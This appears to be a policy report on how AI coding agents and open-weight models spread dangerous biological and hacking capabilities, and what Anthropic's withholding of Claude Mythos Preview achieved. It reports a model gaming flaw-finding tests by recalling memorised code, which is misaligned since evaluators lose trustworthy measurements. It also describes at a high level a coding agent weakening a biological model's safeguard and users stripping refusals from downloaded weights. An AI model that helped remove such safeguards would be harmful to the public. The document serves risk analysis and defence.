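Anthropic released that model in two forms, according to its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. Everyone could use Fable 5.1, which had additional safeguards on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 had a different level of safeguards.

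### Coding agents and specialised biological models

Besides chatbots, biologists use specialised AI models trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biosecurity researchers used to treat the two as separate dangers. Chatbots "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that experts already have, and specialised models "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design things that nobody could design before. The specialised models were hard to use without training, which limited who could benefit.

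Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Centre for the Governance of AI) that this division is breaking down. A coding agent can write and run programs, so it can operate a specialised model for someone who doesn't know how. It could also help people alter such models or build new ones. In their small case study, an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard on an open biological model in one weekend. The researchers shared a draft with governments and AI companies before publishing, and judged the added danger low because better public models already existed.

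This case involved one person who knew a lot about AI, and there was no comparison group, so it doesn't show how an ordinary novice would do. It is better evidence that software skill is becoming less of a barrier, which agrees with what has happened in cybersecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have also beaten the median expert on several tasks in biological design and laboratory automation. RAND's researchers have begun to test agents on this directly. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) concluded that agents' ability to do design work warrants targeted testing.

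The main argument for a limit to what more capable agents can add is that specialised models need data. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The public database of protein structures it was trained on cost about $12 billion and took decades of laboratory work. A better coding agent can reduce the cost of training but has little effect on the cost of collecting data. If harmful uses require data that nobody has yet collected or released, more capable agents will soon stop adding much.

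Righetti and colleagues think data may well be a strong bottleneck, but they are unsure. Some narrow abilities may need little data, and agents could gather material now scattered across many publications. The importance of data probably varies by problem. They recommend controlling access to the most sensitive data and having checks where digital designs become physical, such as screening DNA orders.

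Even a perfect design would still have to be made in the laboratory. An agent that operates specialised software helps a novice with the part of the task that AI already helps with most, and the Active Site results suggest that many novices would then fail at the laboratory work. Trained teams would have less difficulty with that work. Coding agents therefore strengthen the case for studying trained people, especially competent laboratory workers who lack computing skills, a group that hasn't been studied.

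This may not require a frontier model. The case study dates from March 2026, and publicly available agents have since become much better at programming. Open-weight models that are good at writing software could give the same help to people whom the developer of a closed model would refuse or ban.

### Open-weight models in biology

Much less is known about how much open-weight language models can help with biological work than about how well they hack. None of the trials above compared an open-weight model with a closed one. Meta said it tested its open-weight Llama 4 for uplift to novices but published no figures.

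Active Site's trial gives an indirect estimate of how much an open-weight model would help a novice at the bench. Its participants used the frontier models of mid-2025 with the filters off, which is roughly equivalent to using a downloaded model without safeguards. The International AI Safety Report estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the frontier. If that is still true, the best of them should by now match those mid-2025 models in general ability, and a novice using one in December 2026 would get about as much help as Active Site measured, which was modest and might have been zero.

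But nobody has shown that the assumption holds for biology. Estimates of the lag rest mostly on general tests or on specific skills such as programming and hacking, and even within hacking the gap varied widely in CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with closed models. A model trained mainly to write software may be close to the frontier in programming but well behind it in biology. Developers can also leave dangerous biological material out of the training data. This has no close equivalent in cybersecurity, because attacks and ordinary programming require many of the same skills.

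The lag could also be shorter. Filtering the training data protects an open model only while the removed data are hard to get, because anyone who has them can train the model further. Small teams can catch up quickly on specialised models. Righetti and colleagues give the example of Boltz-1, an open model that three graduate students built in four months and that matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. They also report that developers had safety-tested fewer than 2.5% of biological models before release.

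If both open and closed models score above human experts, benchmarks can't settle whether a novice would need a frontier model, since models with similar scores may differ in how well they guide a confused beginner. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group of novices an open-weight model and a comparable group a frontier model, then having both groups do the same bench work. A worrying result for the open-weight model would come too late for its developer to tighten the safeguards, because people would already have downloaded it.

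## How long a withheld capability stays scarce

A capability that one developer withholds stays scarce only until someone else offers it. The developer controls only its own copies of the model, and other companies are working towards the same abilities. Some of them publish their models for anyone to download.

### How a capability spreads

A withheld capability often becomes available soonest through a rival's closed model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview was still better at writing exploits, but anyone who wanted help with other kinds of hacking task had to wait only 16 days. However, GPT-5.5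 had safeguards, and OpenAI could ban people who misused it.

Capabilities also spread because models get cheaper to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing power to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Both costs halved roughly every six or seven months. By 2024, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 did.

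Theft and leaks can make a withheld capability available even sooner. Meta's first Llama model appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos Preview without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. The second case is less serious because Anthropic can cut off access to its servers, while Meta had no way to get back the copies of Llama.

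A developer can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's models. If he is right, selling access to a frontier model helps others catch up with it. Withholding the model would then keep it from criminals and also slow competitors, who couldn't train on its answers.

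### Why open-weight release matters most

Monitoring, filters and account bans work only while the developer controls access to the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the parameters, and can't withdraw the model if it later proves more dangerous than it appeared in testing. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can often undo that training easily.

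GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, shows that a model's refusals at release may matter little. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious hacking requests and held up moderately well against publicly known jailbreaks. CAISI points out that this result applies only to the model as Z.ai published it. Someone running a private copy can remove the refusals, and Z.ai would neither know nor be able to stop them.

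Open-weight models also have benefits for the same reasons. A hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company, and nobody can change or retire the model it depends on. AISI uses open-weight models in some of its safety research.

### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model is behind closed models by giving it the same tests as a series of older closed models. They find the earliest closed model that did about as well and count the time between the two release dates.

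GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. AISI tested it on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, a lag of 131 days. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 204 days.

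AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking comes from these two results. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Across all the subjects CAISI tested, GLM-5.2 was closer to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it about six months behind.

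Other researchers have used the same method and got different answers. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, compiled from many benchmarks. Epoch AI also has a general index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index too, with scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, with American models in five fields, including hacking, software engineering and mathematics.

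| Estimate | Published | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

#### Why the estimates differ

How far a model appears to lag the frontier depends heavily on the tests used. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, though DeepSeek's own technical paper put the gap at three to six months, according to CFR. AISI's short hacking tasks put it five months behind, and on The Last Ones it did worse than a model seven months older that hadn't been at the frontier of hacking even when it was new. CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind.

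Developers report the tests on which their models do well. A model may also have seen public test questions during training, or its developer may have concentrated on the skills that well-known benchmarks measure. CAISI committed to its tests before it had the results, and included some that weren't public. On a well-known public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On a private one that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI's figure is therefore a better guide than DeepSeek's to how well V4 Pro would do on unfamiliar work.

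The estimates also use different end dates. AISI counts up to the open-weight model's release, while Barry counts back from October. The best open-weight model in Barry's comparison, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish its parameters two weeks later. Counting only to the end of August gives a lag of four to six months, so Barry and AISI hardly disagree.

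Raschka reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model should therefore consider when the next strong open-weight release is likely, as well as the average lag.

Raschka compares open-weight models only with closed models that the public could use, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. His figures could therefore understate how long a capability existed before it became freely available. General indexes can also include tests on which nearly every good model now does well. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of school mathematics problems, but they scored about 32% and 71% on difficult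 hacking puzzles. An index weighted heavily toward the mathematics would make the two models look closer at hacking than they are.

The best estimate of how long a withheld hacking capability stays scarce is four to seven months. It comes from tests of hacking skill by AISI, which doesn't sell models, and the other hacking figures are consistent with it once they all measure the same interval. AISI warns against applying the estimate to anything other than hacking, and nobody has published a comparable figure for biological work.

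#### Long tasks

Open-weight models seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports results for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a month after GLM-5.2 came out. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

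This is partly because small differences in reliability compound when each step depends on the one before. An open-weight model could therefore seem to have caught up on single-step tests and still finish far fewer long attacks.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggests that open-weight models are also worse at handling unfamiliar situations, even when they seem strong. That would fit CAISI's results on its private tests. But Clark co-founded Anthropic, whose models compete with open-weight ones, and his general impression is hard to check.

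AISI considers its long-task result weaker than its short-task result because it has far fewer cyber ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so an attacker who did might get further.

A gap in months is an awkward way to compare abilities that are growing quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can complete tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can, and a model seven months behind, about a third as long. If the frontier has sped up since then, the same number of months now amounts to a larger difference in what attackers can do.

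#### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models are catching up at hacking, but the evidence is limited. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump as quickly.

The general figures show no steady trend. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*). Among the releases Raschka measured, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026.

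The lag depends on the decisions of very few companies. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's index, nearly twice the lag of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had stopped publishing their best models that autumn, a capability that an American company withheld would have stayed scarce about three months longer.

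### What price does to the number of users

AISI also compared the cost of one attempt at The Last Ones that used the full allowance of 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $1,000 could pay for 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

This doesn't make DeepSeek V4 Pro the most useful of these models to an attacker, because the $1.19 pays for an attempt, successful or not, and DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than any of the others. Hundreds of attempts can make up for bad luck, but they help very little if a model gets stuck in the same place every time.

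Price matters more on tasks that the cheaper model can do reliably. Among tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, so the budget for 100 such tasks with Opus 4.5 would cover nearly 4,500 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Even at $85, the price probably kept few criminals from trying once. Cheaper models mainly let the same people attack more targets. Harder work can still be expensive. Epoch AI reports spending roughly $1,000 on each working Firefox exploit it produced with GLM-5.3.

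Open-weight models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. AISI compared them with large closed models released months earlier. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark. So ordinary customers don't need an open-weight release to get lower prices, because a smaller closed model offers much the same saving. The release matters to people whom OpenAI or Anthropic would refuse or ban.

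Many of those people can't run the largest open-weight models at home. CAISI rented data-centre chips for its tests, and a criminal can do the same or buy access from a company that hosts the model. Either option creates a payment record and involves a supplier who might notice the misuse. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a good home computer matched the frontier within a year. A capability may therefore become available first to people who can pay for servers, and some months later to anyone with a powerful gaming PC.

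### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues explain why capabilities can spread so fast without the leading companies losing their lead. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computing power and f is how efficiently that money turns into performance. As chips and training methods improve, f rises, with two results:

- **The access effect.** The spending needed for a given level of performance falls, so more developers can reach it.
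- **The performance effect.** The performance that a given amount of spending buys goes up, for the largest developers as well as the small ones.

Suppose a new hacking ability appears first in a model that only a few companies can afford to train. A year or two later, a less wealthy company can train an equally good model, and eventually an individual can. By then, the richest companies have models with newer abilities. They also tend to increase their spending faster than everyone else and keep their best methods secret, which widens the gap. Publishing a model's parameters shortens this process, because people who can't afford to train such a model can then use it.

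Because of the access effect, withholding any one capability works only for a while, though the performance effect means that there may soon be another to withhold. Withholding achieves little, however, once a task has reached what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a company with a slightly better program has no real advantage. Writing a convincing fraudulent email is close to its ceiling, so it makes little difference to a fraudster whether open-weight models are three months behind the frontier or eight. Taking over a well-protected network is far from its ceiling, so what an attacker can attempt this year depends on the length of that lag.

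A lasting lead can also help defenders. If their models stay several months ahead of the attackers', they can look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere. In biology, even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes generally available. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the models' parameters and building in safeguards.

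Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier. But she objects that such a policy has to hold back a fixed level of ability, like helping a novice attack the power grid, and that level costs less to reach every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone who owned a plot of land. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time. She would rather accept that the capability will spread and use the months before it does.

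She supports withholding as a way to lengthen the buffer. The other way is to predict a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparations begin before any model has it. This makes uplift trials more useful, since a clear early result would give hospitals and governments extra time even if no developer withheld anything.

Bernardi and colleagues set out what people could do with that time. They distinguish measures that change which capabilities exist or who can get them from adaptation, which reduces the harm from capabilities that have already spread. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Adaptation can come at three points, which they illustrate with phishing against a company:

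- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt, for instance by keeping the staff's names and contact details off the internet.
- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company might keep false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't tell which ones are real.

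All three work whether an attacker has an old model or a new one, and none takes anything away from honest users. Filtering virology out of a model could hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and people studying diseases.

The delay before a withheld capability spreads helps only if people adapt during it. Bernardi and colleagues observe that some adaptation happens by itself, but that it usually benefits from deliberate planning and effort. British roads, for example, became safer for pedestrians partly because pedestrians took more care, but also because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Aspen Digital reviewed the months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and found that AI had greatly sped up the discovery of software flaws but not their repair.

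A four-month buffer would give careful organisations enough time to install fixes, but many others wouldn't be ready even after eight months. In Verizon's breach data, the median repair took 43 days, but organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws attackers were known to be using. Money or staff to install the fixes would therefore help the slower organisations more than a longer buffer.

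A buffer also helps only people who hear about the danger or get the better tools. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, suggests that a six-month lag could become a useful window if developers shared dangerous capabilities with defenders first, but adds that somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. A small hospital that isn't on the list has to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software. Lawfare points out that limiting access also delays the benefits of a new model and makes it harder for outsiders to check its developer's claims.

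Some preparations take longer than the lag. A company can change its passwords in a week, but vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring can take years. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. If open-weight models are less than a year behind in biology as well, that buffer may be over before most of these measures are in place. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society can cope with such shocks, which would at least show a government where it is least prepared.

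Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, especially if several dangerous capabilities arrive at once. It could also end without any new release if someone found a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. A better tool for running programs, like the one that may explain part of the improvement in RAND's retest, would work with old open-weight models too, and no developer could prevent that by withholding a new model.

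## What withholding Claude Mythos Preview achieved

Claude Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to a real test of withholding. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that wrote exploits almost as well in Anthropic's tests, became available at the end of August, so defenders had a little under five months.

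Anthropic argued that the software industry needed time to prepare, because other developers would soon build similar models and might release them less carefully. The first partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic provided free use of the model and also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers*, the programmer Willison (2026) thought the caution was justified, though he remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention.

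Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in writing exploits. In one Anthropic test, models tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less certain, because public models were already good at that. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux operating system, as saying that AI-written reports of flaws had changed from "slop" to real findings about a month earlier. So some of the repairs that followed would have happened without it.

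### What defenders found

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

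Mozilla provides the closest comparison with an older model. It found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that the search became much more productive, but the new model may not account for all of the gain, because the browser versions were different and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

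Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It reported how many serious flaws had reached each stage by 22 May:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic or its partners had reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
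| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

In about nine cases out of ten, the model was right that a flaw existed, but it often overrated how serious the flaw was. If the unchecked findings were as reliable as the checked ones, the projects contained about 3,900 serious flaws. The stages didn't always happen in order, because some maintainers asked to receive reports before anyone had checked them.

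### How much they fixed

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious open-source flaws reported to them, or about 2% of the estimated 3,900. Fixing one took two weeks on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

These figures cover the first six weeks of Glasswing. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, so many more fixes probably arrived by the end of August. Anthropic also thought it was missing some fixes, since maintainers don't always announce security fixes. Even so, it described the shortage of people to check and repair flaws as a real problem.

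Companies could work faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. That count may include many minor flaws, so it isn't comparable with the 75, but it suggests that repairs depended more on who controlled the code than on having the newest model. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws in their own code the partners had fixed, though it noted that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had put over five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release.

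In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of these partners, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing, with about 200 members, had reached roughly one in a thousand of them. Many others benefited indirectly, since a repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who installs it.

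### How rivals caught up

Other closed models soon had similar abilities. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), GPT-5.5 followed within 16 days, and by late June a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was outperforming Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, on important benchmarks.

Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, according to NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI.

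Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported that the company had trained it specifically to find software flaws, and that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai held back the parameters for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The release came on about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

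Z.ai's two-week delay was a much shorter version of Glasswing. Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings on 18 August, of which it had disclosed 53, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The delay was no longer than the average time maintainers had needed to fix one serious flaw.

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. The first such release came less than three months later. The forecast was about many companies, so this release doesn't refute it, but defenders who had planned for at least six months had about half that.

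### How good GLM-5.3 was

Whether the head start ended in August depends on whether GLM-5.3 really matched Mythos Preview. Four organisations tested it on different skills:

| Tester | Published | Result for GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 17 September | Most capable open-weight model at hacking so far | About four months behind the leading US models |
| Anthropic | 29 September | Working exploits in 12% of attempts | 14% for Mythos |
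| Irregular | October | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, in a similar test |
| Epoch AI | 30 October | Compromised all six Firefox versions tested | Failed against Chrome |

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) gives the figures for the first three. Only Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos, and it found the two nearly equal at writing exploits. Anthropic has an interest in showing that a rival's model is dangerous, but CAISI's estimate is consistent with its finding, since a model released in late August that was four months behind would match the leading American models of late April.

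Irregular tested whole attacks, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It had not seen an open-weight model do better than GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 was still far behind GPT-6 Astra. A scenario counted as completed even if the model managed it only once. The comparison shows that the frontier had advanced and that an attacker limited to open-weight models still lacked some capabilities of the best closed models. It doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview, because GPT-6 Astra came out after GLM-5.3.

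Irregular also found a reason to doubt GLM-5.3's scores for finding flaws. It had planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that remembering the code from training helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed, but that doesn't help it find a flaw that has been in a program from the beginning. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so the problem also affects comparisons with them.

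Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested exploit-writing and rated GLM-5.3 at more than twice the level of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Open-weight models had apparently repeated the closed models' April jump in exploit-writing less than five months later.

GLM-5.3's safeguards were too weak to prevent much misuse. The four tests suggest that the exploit-writing ability Anthropic withheld in April was freely available by September, while the ability to carry out long intrusions probably remained scarcer.

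### The delay between a fix and its delivery

Epoch AI studied the patch gap, the delay between when developers publish the code of a fix and when users receive it in an update. This delay affects everyone who repairs software in public, including Mozilla, which makes Firefox. During the gap, attackers can use the published code to find the flaw while users are still exposed.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used this information to compromise all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, allowing a website to read files on a visitor's computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Epoch AI had already spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests, so $1,000 is the cost of repeating the attack after that work is done.

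Epoch AI spent a similar sum on attacking Chrome and got nothing. Anthropic reported that a smaller variant of GLM-5.3 had built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), an article written by AI agents. The two tests probably weren't equally hard. Epoch AI used the browser's current releases and only information available at the time, so its result is the better guide to the cost of attacking people who keep their browsers up to date.

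Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week. Even if every fix went into the next update, a fix would wait half a week on average, which is longer than the two days at most that GLM-5.3 had for each attempt. Many organisations take far longer to install updates. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out, and delivering them faster. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

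Withholding therefore has a benefit that counts of flaws don't measure. Exploiting the patch gap used to take considerable expertise or special access to a frontier model. While developers controlled access to such models, maintainers could publish a fix with less risk that an attacker would exploit it before users had the update. Publishing the same fix in October was more dangerous. So a head start is most useful for repairs that reach users before it ends, and a flaw whose fix is public but hasn't reached users may put them at greater risk than one that nobody has noticed.

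### "Black October"

On 21 and 22 October, so many serious security problems became public that some people called the month "Black October". The best known were two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, according to *The Unwanted Cybersecurity Awareness Month Gift* (Palmer, 2026). The BBC ran a live page to explain them. GitLab, which many companies use to store their code, fixed a flaw that had the maximum severity score of 10 and affected versions going back 12 years (The Hacker News, *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE*, 2026).

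Finding a flaw is different from attacking someone with it. A severity score describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, so a flaw can score 10 even if no one has used it in an attack.

**Flaws that people reported**

PHP's emergency fixes came after a report of the flaws leaked, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026), so someone had evidently told the developers about them in confidence. GitLab announced its flaw along with a fix. A researcher said Claude had broken security keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites. One of the keys was the number 4, so a much older model could probably have done the same.

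Some of the danger came from human mistakes rather than AI models. Besides the PHP leak, someone posted details of Linux flaws in the wrong group chat, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026). A leak like that removes the time maintainers would have had to prepare a fix in private.

Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary of a newsletter, reports several attacks. Someone published a version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models, that contained a password stealer. The hosting company Zeabur decided to close after attackers compromised 321,810 accounts. A week later, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before AI could help with them, so the Binance case is poor evidence of what AI has changed.

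The break-in at ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers, has the clearest link to AI. Microsoft attributed it to a Chinese-aligned group that used a freely available program for running AI hacking agents. The group targeted more than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft accounts, with about 2,900 login attempts a minute, and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. Although the program is open, such programs can work with either closed or open-weight models, and it is unclear from the summary which kind the group used.

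Nothing in the public record links any of these October attacks to an open-weight model, though misuse of downloaded models seldom leaves a record. The strongest evidence that attackers used such models is the marked rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported, which began just after GLM-5.3 came out. But the NCSC blamed the rise on resold access to closed models as well as on cheap open ones. It also saw no attackers exploiting new weaknesses, so they may not have used the exploit-writing ability that Anthropic withheld.

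The wave of disclosures could partly be a success for defenders, since each flaw that someone reports and fixes leaves one fewer for attackers to find. But flaws in software as widely used as PHP and GitLab were still open more than six months after Glasswing began. Either the programme had missed them, or the repairs had come too slowly.

### The head start and its critics

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) present Anthropic's view that in these months Glasswing gave defenders "a head start before malicious actors had access to similarly capable models". They also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems.

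Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued in early October that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine". By then, GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought an April leak would have caused more incidents but looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He was arguing against people who had predicted much worse, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

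On 30 October, after the wave of disclosures, Lambert (2026) partly reconsidered his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but was nervous, writing "I'm not sure fine is the right word". He now expected an expensive period in which the whole industry would have to change how it maintains software. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted instability but not collapse.

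The evidence supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim. Defenders found thousands of serious flaws before a comparable open-weight model existed, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single release. There is no evidence that criminals had a model as good at writing exploits during those months, although at least one unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview through a vendor. There is less support for claiming that everyone else had become safer, because maintainers had fixed few of the open-source flaws by May.

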